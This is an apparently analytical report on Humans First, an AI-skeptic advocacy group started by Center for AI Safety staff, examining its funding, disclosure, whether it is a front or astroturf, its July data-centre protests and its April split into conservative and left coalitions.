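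CAIS's other donors make the money even harder to trace. Grantable lists nine grantmakers that gave CAIS $13 million in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave about 70% of that, all in 2023. Two of the others, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program, manage accounts through which individuals can give anonymously. The total would not include gifts that people made directly to CAIS.

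OpenAI's nonprofit foundation gave CAIS $333,333 in 2024, which is awkward for Humans First because OpenAI is one of the "Big AI" companies whose money the group asked politicians to refuse. Its conservative critics seem to have missed this. Schachtel has called the group's complaints about Big AI hypocritical because of its indirect connection to Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, but the OpenAI foundation's donation would have been a better example.

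Other critics have drawn the opposite conclusion from CAIS's funding. Spitfire News recalled a Politico report from two years earlier that CAIS was lobbying Congress heavily while taking money from people in the technology and AI industries. Some of these critics suspected that groups like CAIS were a cover for the largest AI companies, whose preferred policies would benefit from talk of extinction. CAIS disputed this. Critics have thus cited CAIS's donors to accuse it both of secretly serving the AI industry and of secretly trying to restrict it. The donor list cannot establish which accusation, if either, is right.

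Kremer's two other claims to the Examiner are easier to check. She said Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years. The exit grant came about two years and seven months before her interview, so "several" overstates the gap, but her point is basically right. She also said Humans First had already separated from CAIS when she joined. That may be true legally, since the group became its own corporation in January. But a fuller separation is hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's account, in which CAIS staff were asking for names when he suggested hers.

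### What the group disclosed

At the Manhattan meeting in March, a Spitfire News reporter asked where Humans First's funding came from, and an organiser answered that CAIS had originally incubated the group. Ornstein told NBC News the same and mentioned the loan without being asked. These answers suggest that CAIS was not trying to hide its role.

The timing weakens this a little, because both reports appeared after The Dossier's essay had begun to circulate, so neither shows that the group would have been as frank without the accusation. But the Spitfire article doesn't mention Schachtel or Sacks, and its reporter seems to have asked an ordinary question and got a direct answer.

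The founders' absence from the group's website is the stronger part of Schachtel's case. He didn't publish a copy of the page, so readers have to rely on his description. Spitfire News used the same site as its source for the group's application for charitable status, so the site did discuss the group's legal position. It is unclear whether it mentioned CAIS. An archived copy from early March would show what the site said at the time.

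If Schachtel described the site accurately, most people who came across Humans First would not have learned that an AI safety nonprofit had started it, since few people who visit a website or attend a town hall ask the organisers who lent them money. The group would then meet the looser standard in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, which covers ties that a group has "minimized". But it did not hide those ties, because a reporter could learn the truth by asking and the incorporation papers listed the founders' real names.

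The omission could have been innocent. New organisations often leave founders who have left off their websites, and Zhang and Agarwal kept their jobs at CAIS. But the group also had an obvious motive to omit them, because a connection to CAIS would have put off many of the conservatives it wanted to reach. No public evidence shows which was the reason.

Humans First named its lender, and the law did not require it to disclose more. AI safety groups, like their opponents, often say little about who funds them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more open, for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing its donors.

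Fuller disclosure would not have been difficult. Humans in Control is a similar grassroots campaign that also began in January 2026. *Announcing Humans in Control*, its post on LessWrong, named its founder, the executive director who took over in August, and its paired charitable and lobbying arms. LessWrong is a forum popular with people who worry about AI, and they were unlikely to hold this information against the campaign. Humans First was addressing conservatives, many of whom would have held such information against it, so disclosure would have been more useful to them.

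### Who directs the group

Most of what the people involved have said about control does not establish who controlled Humans First. CAIS, for example, replied by disowning Effective Altruism, but it could reject that movement completely and still secretly run Humans First.

The reply is at least believable. Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support, and The New York Times wrote that CAIS "has had" ties to the movement, without calling it an Effective Altruist organisation. Hostility to Effective Altruism is also not unusual among people who want to restrain AI. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should take over the cause. This is a problem for Schachtel's label for the group. The claim that it is a front for Effective Altruists is separate from the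 claim that it is a front for CAIS, and also needs evidence that the movement directs CAIS.

Allen and Kremer both insist that nobody controls them. Kremer told Transformer that she was "not for sale" and had not known what Effective Altruism was until a couple of months earlier. These statements are weak evidence either way, since the leader of a real front group would also deny being controlled, or might not know about it. If Kremer was unaware of the movement, she could not have knowingly worked for it, but she could still be its unwitting public face, which was the Examiner's other suggestion.

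Jason Hausenloy, who leads policy work at CAIS, gave a friendlier account. Speaking to Transformer in a personal capacity, he said Humans First was aligned with CAIS's mission and that "both we and Humans First can get behind" a focus on everyday Americans. He described two organisations that happened to agree, but one would expect an incubator to agree with a group it had set up, or a sponsor with its front, so his remark doesn't help distinguish between the two relationships.

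The group's actions are better evidence than its leaders' statements. Its first campaign asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from a list of companies that included Anthropic. Moskovitz is an investor in Anthropic, which is a major donor to the network that supports pro-regulation candidates. A candidate who signed the pledge would have had to turn that money down. This would have been an odd campaign for Moskovitz or the wider movement to choose if either had controlled the group. It is weaker evidence against control by CAIS, which might have been glad to see Anthropic lose influence.

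Berrien presented evidence that the group used Action Network, a progressive organising platform. Experienced progressive organisers ran the group's left wing in March, and they could well have brought the software with them. The discovery embarrassed a group that now called itself conservative, but it did not connect the group to CAIS or to Effective Altruist donors.

### Allen and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

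Schachtel also emphasized that Allen had come to the group through the meetings behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Other participants told The Verge that Tegmark had invited them too. The attendee list for the New Orleans meeting was private, and the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not who said it. Such secrecy makes outsiders suspicious, but politicians and diplomats often use the rule so that opponents can talk freely.

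The participants helped write the declaration. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*, the coalition drafted it in a series of workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. It contains 33 principles under five headings, starting with "Keeping Humans in Charge". Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, could not go to New Orleans but helped draft the text. She told The Verge that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

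The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the campaign group Pause AI also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Nobody has suggested that Tegmark controlled the teachers' union, and his invitation is no better evidence that he controlled Allen.

The dates don't fit Schachtel's version well either. By Allen's account, he was discussing Humans First with Zhang and Hendrycks in the summer of 2025, months before the New Orleans conference in January. The Future of Life Institute did not incorporate Humans First, and nobody has reported that it lent the group money. Allen's presence at the meetings shows that he knew several people in AI safety and that they wanted conservatives involved, and he has never hidden either fact.

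Allen's departure is some evidence that he was not running the group by April, since the split between left and right went ahead despite his objections. It is unclear who was, because Transformer and the Examiner both quote Kremer's reasons for the change without reporting who made the decision. In August the group had still not announced an executive director, who would normally manage it day to day. A vote by a board without CAIS employees would be strong evidence that the group had become independent, while a decision made at CAIS would strongly support Schachtel's claim.

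On the current evidence, Humans First is better described as incubated by CAIS than as a front for it. CAIS employees created the group, lent it money and helped to find its leaders, which is what incubators do, and its organisers used that word themselves. The unpaid loan and the reported second incorporation in March are reasons to think that its separation from CAIS was slower or less complete than Kremer suggests. Schachtel's claim that the founders "operate in the shadows" goes further than this evidence supports.

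### What tax filings could show

Some of the missing information should become public in 2027. Most tax-exempt organisations must file a yearly information return, Form 990, according to the notes on ProPublica's page about an unrelated charity, *Child Safety Network Inc*. The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after an organisation's financial year ends. A group that uses the calendar year must file its 2026 return by 17 May 2027, because the 15th is a Saturday, or by 15 November 2027 with an automatic extension. CAIS's 2025 return will not cover Humans First, which did not exist until January 2026.

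The loan could show up on the balance sheets that both organisations have to report. CAIS would list the total it is owed in loans and Humans First would list its total debts, so neither balance sheet has to name the other party. If Humans First had no other borrowing, its figure would be what it still owed CAIS at the end of the year. If it had repaid the loan by then, the year-end balance sheets might not show it.

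Schedule L, a more detailed section, covers loans and other dealings with insiders. For each loan, the filer must report the original amount, the balance and whether the board approved the arrangement. Loans between two nonprofits do not automatically belong there, but this one might if Humans First treats CAIS as its founder or as a major contributor. If CAIS forgave the loan or gave the group a grant, it would normally have to name Humans First in the part of its own return that lists grants to other organisations.

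Schedule R is the part most relevant to the charge that Humans First was a front. It requires a nonprofit to list any organisation it controlled at any time in the year, including any whose board it could appoint or whose directors were mostly its own people. If CAIS staff held a majority on the board of Humans First even for a few weeks in January 2026, CAIS should report it. The schedule would not show informal influence, such as a lender's advice that a borrower feels unable to ignore.

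Humans First's own return may contain much less information than CAIS's, because groups with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can file a shorter form. Borrowed money does not count as receipts, so Humans First could qualify if it was funded mostly by its loan in 2026. CAIS is too large to file the shorter form, which makes its return the better one to check.

The group's application for charitable status could be available sooner. Once the Internal Revenue Service approves such an application, the organisation must show it to anyone who asks. The application names the directors and includes a budget. Humans First had applied by March, when CAIS's involvement in the group was most recent.

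## Was it grassroots or astroturf?

Humans First began as a project of professional advocates and has not yet shown that it has a large following of its own. But the people who came to its meetings and protests were real, and some of the July protesters had been fighting data centres before the group took up the cause. Neither "grassroots" nor "astroturf" describes the group well, because each term combines several separate claims.

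### What the words mean

Grassroots activity draws its people and direction from ordinary participants, while astroturf imitates it and hides who is behind it. A lot of political organising falls between the two. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied the American consultants whom companies, trade associations and advocacy groups pay to get citizens to contact their legislators or turn up at hearings. Much of their work is finding people who already agree with the client and making it easy for them to act. Walker reserves the word "astroturf" for campaigns that fabricate support, reward people heavily for taking part or conceal the sponsor.

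Researchers who study online campaigns look for central coordination. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch, Stier and colleagues, 2020) examined accounts that South Korea's intelligence service secretly ran during the 2012 presidential election. Staff who pose as independent citizens tend to cut corners, so their accounts post the same message at nearly the same time. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), by the same team, found that on average 74% of the accounts in campaigns that Twitter exposed behaved this way, while ordinary users hardly ever did. This test would suit the charge against Humans First because it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives, but nobody appears to have run it on the accounts that promote the group.

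It helps to ask separately who started a campaign, who pays for it, whether the people taking part are real and sincere, and whether the sponsor is hidden, because a group can do badly on one of these and well on another. When a trade union pays for coaches to take its members to a march under the union's banner, the march has a professional organiser and a wealthy sponsor, but few people would call it fake. Three friends who post under fifty invented names are faking public support even though they have no sponsor.

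### The Tea Party as a precedent

Amy Kremer often compares her new cause with the Tea Party. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), which broke the news of the July protests, she said the same "disconnect between the elites and the base" lay behind both. The Tea Party's opponents called it astroturf too. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, made the charge in April 2009 and blamed some of the richest people in America.

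The political scientists Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson tested that idea in *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (2012). They interviewed activists and sat in on local meetings in Massachusetts, Virginia and Arizona, and found about a thousand local groups across the country by searching the web. They concluded that three forces together had created the Tea Party. Volunteers, most of them older, white and middle-class, ran the local groups. National free-market organisations with rich backers, such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, supplied training, speakers and policy ideas. Conservative media, above all Fox News, publicised the protests and gave scattered activists a sense of belonging to one movement.

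Many members disagreed with the national organisations about Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people. The organisations hoped to shrink or privatise the programmes, while these members relied on both and believed they had earned them. That disagreement is good evidence that the members were sincere. It also meant that national spokesmen could claim to speak for local groups that had never elected them.

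Pelosi was therefore partly right about the Tea Party's funding, but wrong about the people who took part. Kremer had experience of both the grassroots and the professional sides of the movement. She organised some of the earliest protests, according to Transformer, and then chaired the Tea Party Express, a project of a political action committee run by Republican consultants. Its buses took speakers from city to city, and local activists helped gather the crowds.

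The Tea Party was more than a donors' project because its local groups met regularly, chose their own leaders and raised small sums themselves, so they did not need a national sponsor to keep going. A similar network would be the best evidence that Humans First is a grassroots movement.

CAIS started Humans First and lent it money, which the organisers acknowledged but did little to advertise. That leaves the participants.

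### The March town halls

Schachtel complained that the group's Instagram account consisted almost entirely of insiders. That may have been fair in its first days online, when the account had little to show except the group's own staff. If he meant the accounts the group followed, there were very few to judge by, as Spitfire News counted 13 in March.

Spitfire News estimated that more than 50 people attended the Manhattan town hall, the group's ninth in March, while NBC News estimated close to 75. Either turnout is respectable for a new group on a weekday night, but far too small to show a mass movement.

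The audience seems to have been genuine. Reporters met a therapist whose patients were taking personal dilemmas to chatbots, and a 20-year-old engineering student worried about entry-level jobs. Some neighbours came to ask whether data centres would raise their electricity bills, and several engineers from AI companies also attended. One man told Spitfire News he came because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A week earlier, one of the book's authors had praised a Humans First meeting that followed his talk at Harvard. Some of the group's early audience therefore came through the AI safety movement. They could still be sincere, but the crowd was not a cross-section of the public.

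Staff had set the direction before the audience arrived. They chose the neighbourhood because AI companies were spending millions there to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wants to regulate them, and they brought a finished pledge for politicians to sign. The audience could ask questions and sign up to help. Most advocacy groups work this way, but it falls short of a movement whose participants set its direction.

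The Manhattan meeting was also visibly left-wing. All three organisers who spoke had backgrounds in left-wing organising, and some audience members wore merchandise supporting the city's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Joe Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. In July, Spitfire News wrote that the group had rallied New York leftists "while quietly being orchestrated by MAGA Republicans". This is Schachtel's accusation with the sides swapped. "Quietly" is hard to reconcile with the outlet's own March article, which said that MAGA members were all over the group's social media accounts.

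### The July protests

In June, Humans First had rallies planned in at least 13 places in five states. On 18 July there were 142 in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). Texas had the most, with 18. The number grew quickly because the group advertised a date on social media and invited local groups to sign themselves up, as Transformer reported. This gave Humans First little say over who hosted the protests.

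The crowds were mostly small. Chris Barron, the group's spokesperson, told Reuters he had no national or city-by-city count but was "thrilled with the turnout". Local organisers said fewer people than expected had come in some rural areas and in major cities such as Atlanta. One of the group's critics, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, attended a protest in West Virginia and described it in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*.

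| Place | Crowd | Source of the count | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | More than 30; more than 40 | Transformer; Spitfire News | A local residents' alliance |
| Imperial County, California | Around 50 | A local leader, to Reuters | A left-leaning resident, among others |
| Atlanta, Georgia | About a dozen | A volunteer, to Reuters | Not reported |
| Tyler, Texas | About a dozen | Reuters | A first-time activist and self-described "political nomad" |
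| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12 to 15 at its peak | Steidler | Not reported |

Steidler left after little more than half an hour, so his figure could be low. The Imperial County figure comes from someone who helped lead the protest, so it could be high. These five crowds averaged about 25 people. If the other protests were similar, some 3,500 people took part nationally, though reporters did not choose the five places at random and the true total could easily be half or twice that. The Tea Party was much larger at a similar age. Nate Silver, the polling analyst, estimated that more than 300,000 people attended its Tax Day protests of April 2009 in about 350 places, an average of close to 900 at each.

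Kenilworth is the best-documented of the July protests. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, was building a $1.8 billion data centre there, and locals had formed the Union County Residents Alliance Coalition to oppose it. More than 100 of its members and their neighbours had already argued with the borough council at a meeting. The coalition led the protest, according to Spitfire News, and Humans First provided a national date and a name. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* described "dozens" of people shouting in heavy rain and wildfire smoke.

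Few of the protesters had come for Humans First, and none who spoke to Transformer seemed to know much about the group beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the event, learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the 6 January rally. Some progressives had emailed Spaziani beforehand, worried that the group might also stand for white nationalism or attacks on women's rights. Schachtel had given conservatives the opposite warning, about hidden progressives. Spaziani went ahead because her concern was the data centre.

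She had decided to act after seeing a Facebook advertisement twice. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for the ad, and it is unclear who did. No one has produced evidence that anybody paid the protesters.

Elsewhere the hosts did not share Humans First's aims. Weisberger (2026) reported in *The newest bipartisan issue* that members of No Data Centers Hernando County, a Florida group whose protest was part of the day, want a permanent ban. Kremer told Reuters that she does not support even a temporary halt to approvals. This resembles the gap that Skocpol and Williamson found between Tea Party members and their national allies, and it likewise suggests that the protesters had views of their own.

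Unlike Tea Party groups, which thought of themselves as the Tea Party, the Kenilworth coalition saw itself as a residents' alliance that had used someone else's day of action. If Humans First closed, the coalition would probably carry on much as before. The July protests are strong evidence of grassroots opposition to data centres and much weaker evidence that Humans First has a grassroots following.

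Humans First's founders recruited Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, but some coverage also made the group's origin seem more grassroots by crediting her with starting it. Reuters called her a co-founder, and Steidler, a critic of the group, wrote that she had founded it.

### Members, chapters and donors

Humans First does not appear to have published a membership total, a list of chapters or any figure for small donations. This information would make it much easier to judge whether the group is grassroots. If 20,000 people were each giving $15 a month, the group would have a following of its own, whoever had founded it. A mailing list of people who once signed a petition would be much weaker evidence of support.

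Humans First's known structure is mostly appointed staff. Alice Rothbauer, the Florida director in March, was vice chair of the Republican Party in Sarasota County. Cathy Latham, the Texas director, was one of the Georgia Republicans who signed alternate electoral certificates for Trump after the 2020 election. By August the group had hired six new advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns or the wider MAGA movement, according to Transformer. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, noted that Kremer herself is listed as a Georgia member of the Republican National Committee, the party's governing body. These backgrounds are good evidence that the group's leaders are real conservatives. But the leaders are experienced party activists, and they were not chosen by a membership.

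The group sent a bus around the country on an "AI Data Center Revolt" tour, much as the Tea Party Express had done. It left Texas on 12 September and made its 29th stop in Brigham City, Utah, on 30 September, according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*. Many residents of the surrounding county already opposed a large data centre there. Kylie Kremer, a senior adviser to the group and Amy Kremer's daughter, said that small towns often lacked the money to fight such projects and that the tour was meant to "give people hope". Same-day visits like this can help a local campaign get noticed, but they do not build a local chapter.

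Kremer seems to know that Humans First lacks a grassroots base like the Tea Party's. She told Transformer in August that the group would soon start training grassroots organisers more deliberately. It would begin to build that base if it did so and those organisers set up groups that met without its staff.

### The later accusations

Most of the accusations made after the group turned conservative were about its politics. Only Logan Dobson alleged astroturfing in the strictest sense, by claiming that protesters were AI-generated. That claim was apparently wrong, since reporters from Transformer, Spitfire News and The New Republic stood among real protesters in Kenilworth.

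Parker Thayer found from the privacy policy on Humans First's website that the group used Action Network, the progressive organising platform. Berrien argued in the Daily Wire that a right-leaning organisation would be unlikely to choose the service or to qualify for it. If he is right about qualifying, Humans First probably signed up before April, while it still had a left wing. The group was still using the software in June, after it had turned conservative, so it had been careless or in a hurry.

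Berrien's other main point, that the "nonpartisan" label was "a significant walk-back" from "America First", gets the order wrong. NBC reported the label in March, before the group adopted the slogan in April. The group is still open to criticism for changing its identity within weeks of its launch.

He also wrote that water use, energy and noise had historically mattered more to environmentalists than to Republican voters. That may be true, but in 2026 many Republican voters opposed nearby data centres, so a protest about noise and water isn't evidence that the left is behind it.

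A few days after the July protests, Townhall published the broadest of these accusations, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026), which relied on a Fox News Digital review of the protests. Fox had found that the Humans First website listed a chapter of the Illinois Green Party as the organiser of a protest outside Chicago, that a congressional candidate affiliated with the party had organised another, and that protesters in Gilroy, California, held signs against the immigration agency ICE. Fox also said footage from five of the protests showed sparse crowds.

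These details are plausible and fit what reporters saw elsewhere. But Fox wrote that Humans First had enlisted "the help of" Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists, while Curtis wrote that a network of them was "behind" the group. Fox's evidence supports only the first, weaker claim. Anyone could offer to host a protest, and Humans First had told Axios a month earlier that it welcomed everyone, although its main aim was to rally conservatives. Hosting a protest near Chicago does not show that Greens run an organisation chaired by a member of the Republican National Committee. Steidler made a similar mistake when he treated a protester's T-shirt supporting a Democratic candidate as a sign that the group was not conservative.

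Curtis's article also praised the Innovation Council and reproduced two of its posts, one mocking the turnout. The council is apparently the same operation as Innovation Council Action, which Schachtel advises. Small crowds are a fair criticism of a group that had promised a second Tea Party. But if anything they are slight evidence against fakery, since a sponsor willing to pay for protesters would presumably have paid for more than a dozen in Atlanta.

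Marc Andreessen promoted a more extreme version of the charge, a thread on X that presented Humans First as a socialist group opposed to ICE. The thread cited Schachtel's essay, but The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* pointed out that the essay had accused Effective Altruists of founding the group. The magazine instead read the essay as describing activists worried about AI safety who started an organisation and then handed it to conservatives, which "sounds like coalition-building, not deceit". This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a group's origin alone makes it astroturf, but it assumes that the founders handed over control, which the public record has not settled.

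### What the polls can show

Humans First says it speaks for the Republican base, and polls suggest that much of the base agrees with it about data centres. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, cited a Heatmap Pro survey in which 63% of Trump's 2024 voters opposed a data centre near their home, compared with 78% of Kamala Harris's voters. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Americans approved of the pace of data centre construction, and 14% would support a data centre for a technology company's AI projects in their own community. Most Republicans also favour guardrails on AI in general, according to a poll that Kremer often cites.

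Republicans were already as wary of AI as Democrats in Pew's 2025 poll, before Humans First existed, so the group did not create this worry. Because the worry was already widespread, the group had no need to invent supporters, which makes the crudest form of the astroturf charge, that its supporters were fake, less likely.

But many people agree with a group without joining it. About 77 million people voted for Trump in 2024, so the Heatmap figure would imply that nearly 49 million Trump voters do not want a data centre nearby. The July protests drew perhaps a few thousand people of all parties. Most people never act on their opinions, and those who do may prefer a neighbourhood association, a church or a candidate to a national group they have barely heard of.

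The questions are also broader than the group's programme. Someone who wants "guardrails" might be content with the single, light federal standard that much of the industry favours. People who object to a noisy data centre nearby may have no view on whether the government should test AI models before release, a policy Humans First asked Trump for in May. No published poll seems to cover whether Republicans have heard of Humans First or would want it to speak for them.

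## What changed in April: from two wings to one

When Humans First split in mid-April 2026, the conservative coalition kept the name and the left coalition was supposed to become a separate organisation. The split changed the group's public identity a great deal but probably affected its daily work less, because the two coalitions had mostly spoken to different audiences from the start.

### Nonpartisan, bipartisan and cross-partisan

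A nonpartisan organisation is attached to no party, but it can still have a strong ideology. American charities, for example, may not support candidates, and a charity run entirely by conservatives can obey that rule. A bipartisan project has the backing of both parties, or of politicians from both, as when a Republican and a Democrat sponsor a bill together. A cross-partisan group recruits people from both parties to work on an issue without asking them to leave their parties.

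In March Humans First called itself nonpartisan. Its tagline, as quoted by The Dossier, began "nonpartisan social movement", and Spitfire News reported that organisers stressed the same word at the Manhattan town hall.

Humans First had already described itself as "bipartisan", the label Schachtel preferred. Its job advertisement *Campaign and Strategy Director*, evidently written before the launch, announced a "highly ambitious, bipartisan social movement". The director was to keep the group attractive to people of both parties and to prepare for anything that might "challenge balance or neutrality". After the split, the left coalition's job advertisements also called the original group bipartisan.

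"Cross-partisan" best describes the March version of Humans First, which organised progressives and conservatives separately, each under a director from their own side. "Nonpartisan" was also accurate but left out this structure, the group's most unusual feature. The group was not bipartisan in the strict sense, because neither party backed it.

The same advertisement weakens one of Schachtel's smaller complaints, that the founders did not mention they would later incorporate a companion lobbying entity. In the advertisement, they told job applicants that Humans First would be a 501(c)(3) with an affiliated 501(c)(4). They did not name CAIS, although they listed access to "top talent" in AI safety research as a benefit.

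### The announcement

Kremer, the group's new chair, attacked "Big Tech billionaires" in the press release announcing the change, which the Washington Examiner quoted. She said they had "deplatformed President Trump" and silenced people with doubts about COVID, and now wanted an "unfettered ability" to develop dangerous AI.

Kremer was already writing this way before the rebrand. In her Washington Times article of 8 April, she accused the same billionaires of silencing Trump after the 2020 election and deplatforming anyone who challenged "the COVID-19 narrative". She called MAGA "our movement" and described discussing AI with its supporters at the Conservative Political Action Conference in Dallas. The newspaper identified her as "now at Humans First", and the article did not mention the group's left wing.

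Kremer opened that article with a warning about people who co-opt political movements for their own ends, by which she meant technology billionaires. Three weeks earlier, Schachtel had accused the founders of Kremer's group of much the same thing.

| | March 2026 | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "Nonpartisan social movement" | "Grassroots conservatives" |
| Structure | One organisation with two coalitions | A conservative organisation, with a left-of-centre one to be set up separately |
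| Amy Kremer | Director of Conservative Coalitions | Chair |
| Alexander McCoy | Left Coalition Director | Helped with the separation, then left |
| Joe Allen | Senior fellow | Left over the split |
| Complaint about the industry | A small elite controls AI | Billionaires who censored conservatives control AI |

The two coalitions were already working separately in March. Kremer and Alice Rothbauer, a local Republican official, represented the group in Florida, and Allen promoted the tour on Bannon's podcast. Spitfire News described people in Manhattan sharing their pronouns, invoking Bernie Sanders and comparing Peter Thiel to the Terminator. McCoy told that audience he had made "weird bedfellows" in the fight, including people he agreed with on almost nothing else. Transformer suggested that two partisan bodies under a nonpartisan umbrella might operate much like two legally separate ones.

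A New York Times report, reprinted in the Miami Herald, used the new label within weeks, calling Humans First "a conservative anti-AI group", and in October Gold described it as "conservative-led". The group now had a conservative identity and leadership, but its largest event, the July protests, was still cross-partisan.

### Kremer's explanation

Besides their different ways of working, Kremer told the Washington Examiner, left and right used different words: "our lexicon is different".

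The left coalition's recruiting supports her on the vocabulary. *Michigan Lead Organizer*, a job advertisement for the planned left-of-centre organisation, has a sentence structured like the one in Kremer's press release. Both start with "the same Big Tech billionaires", list what those billionaires have done, and finish with the unfettered power over AI that they "now want". Kremer's list covers their treatment of Trump and of people who questioned the COVID narrative. The progressive list covers concentrated wealth, weaker protections for workers and the damage social media has done to public debate. Many readers who liked one version would have disliked the other.

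The resemblance also suggests that the two halves were sharing drafts, or that one was adapting the other's text. Their different vocabularies, a problem in front of an audience, apparently did little to hinder their work together in private.

Kremer also told Transformer that a movement accomplishes nothing unless the people in it trust its leaders. She said that the left's supporters disliked Trump, that she had not wanted Kamala Harris, and that their followers would disagree about this too. Her argument is plausible, especially as McCoy had organised events for Harris, but it applied equally in January. The founders had foreseen the problem, since they were advertising then for someone to protect the group's balance.

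Her account explains why a joint organisation would be difficult, but it does less to explain why this one gave up within weeks of its launch. The published interviews contain no example of a campaign that failed because the two sides could not agree. Allen, a prominent conservative in the group, left when the experiment ended, so at least one conservative thought it was worth continuing.

### Pressure from the White House's allies

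Transformer wrote that criticism of Humans First "seems to have played a significant role" in the rebrand, because Trump listens to some of the critics and has a record of distrusting groups that are friendly with Democrats. A group with a left wing would have been easy to discredit with him.

The timing fits this explanation, since the group turned conservative a month after Sacks shared Schachtel's accusation. But that is only modest evidence, because the group was so young that almost all the events in its history happened within a month or two of each other. Transformer did not attribute the explanation to anyone inside Humans First, and its use of "seems" suggests that the explanation was partly the reporter's own inference.

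If the group did hope to quiet its critics, it failed, and Transformer found that the rebrand had, if anything, angered them further. Some free-market conservatives disliked Kremer's history and her appeals to class grievance, and the group's turn to data centres made this worse. The failure isn't evidence against the explanation, since people often make concessions that their critics turn out not to want.

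### The strategic explanation

The Washington Examiner gave a more general reason, saying conservative groups were the best way to get a message heard in a Republican Washington.

The left coalition gave a fuller version of this in *Michigan Lead Organizer*. It said Humans First had concluded that the "fastest path to federal legislation" was to have two grassroots organisations with similar policy goals, one for conservatives and one for progressives and liberals. This is the closest thing to an official statement of the strategy. But it was written to recruit progressives, so if a post by David Sacks had caused the split, the coalition would probably not have said so there.

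A second advertisement, *Executive Director*, was for someone to lead the same left-of-centre organisation, get federal AI legislation passed between 2027 and 2030, and build influence in time for the 2028 election. Republicans might not control Washington for all of that period. Two organisations would let the founders work with whichever party was in power, while a single conservative group would be badly placed under a Democratic Congress or president.

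The strategy had produced mixed results by late summer. Axios reported that Bannon and Brendan Steinhauser, who had recommended Kremer for the job, signed the group's May letter to Trump alongside her. She was still meeting members of Congress on 22 July. But according to Axios's sources, the group still had no influence in the White House in August. Barron answered that the president would come to understand "what the base of his party wants". That amounts to a different route to influence, persuading voters first and relying on them to move Trump.

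The group also had some conservative access before it rebranded, on Bannon's podcast and in Florida. It is hard to identify any access it gained only because the left coalition had gone.

Kremer's explanation, Transformer's and the Examiner's can all be true. The friction between left and right and the Republican hold on Washington both existed in January, when the group was incorporated, while Sacks's public attack came only in March. The most natural reading is that the attack made an already awkward arrangement harder to sustain, and so brought on a split that the founders had other reasons to want. This is an inference. If emails or board minutes show that the founders were planning two organisations before Schachtel's essay appeared, then the criticism did not cause the plan, though it may have hurried it.

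### The left coalition after April

The founders intended the left coalition to survive. A job advertisement for an executive director offered $250,000 to $300,000 a year to run a charity and a lobbying arm under a board of directors, with applications due by 3 June. Another, for a Michigan lead organiser, offered $120,000 a year on a six-month contract starting that summer. The organiser would build relationships with unions, faith communities, students and local campaigns against data centres.

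The two groups separated slowly. Both advertisements described Humans First as "the conservative arm", which makes the groups sound like parts of one enterprise. Applicants for the Michigan job were told to email someone called Alex, presumably McCoy, at a Humans First address. The left coalition was therefore still using the conservative group's name and systems after the announcement, though shared email is common in the early months of a spin-off.

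According to Transformer, the separation was still unfinished in August. Each half was to have its own executive director, but neither had announced one. McCoy had worked on the separation and then left, for reasons Transformer did not report.

The left coalition called itself "well-funded" in one job advertisement and promised "serious backers" in the other, without naming any. Job advertisements tend to exaggerate funding, but Humans First itself was looking for donors and had not repaid CAIS. If the left coalition really was better off, identifying the person or foundation funding it would reveal a lot about who stood behind the original group.

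The coalition may now exist under another name. *Organizing Director* advertised a job at an unnamed AI advocacy group that planned to launch in late summer 2026, with staff from the climate movement, unions and progressive campaigns. The group's aims closely match those in the Michigan advertisement, including an economy that serves more than "just Big AI" and the defence of "essential freedoms". *Careers*, the recruitment page of a new advocacy group called Irreplaceable, lists the same aims and shares whole phrases with *Organizing Director*, including the promise to "amplify everyday voices".

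Irreplaceable is therefore very probably the unnamed group, and it could well be the former left coalition. The second conclusion is less certain, because neither page mentions Humans First and advocacy groups often borrow each other's wording. If it is right, the left coalition has replaced "left-of-center" with "broad-based", the opposite of Humans First's move from "nonpartisan" to "conservative". Irreplaceable's page lists no open jobs, which could mean that the organisation is fully staffed or that it has stalled.

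### Allen leaves and Trump veterans arrive

Allen had left Bannon's podcast after five years to help start Humans First. He had voted for Trump, but he told Spitfire News in March that the president had recently been wrong more than once. He also saw anti-establishment voters on both the left and the right turning against AI, and a group for conservatives alone could not bring them together. He told Transformer that he was willing to try for nonpartisanship even if it was "a pipe dream."

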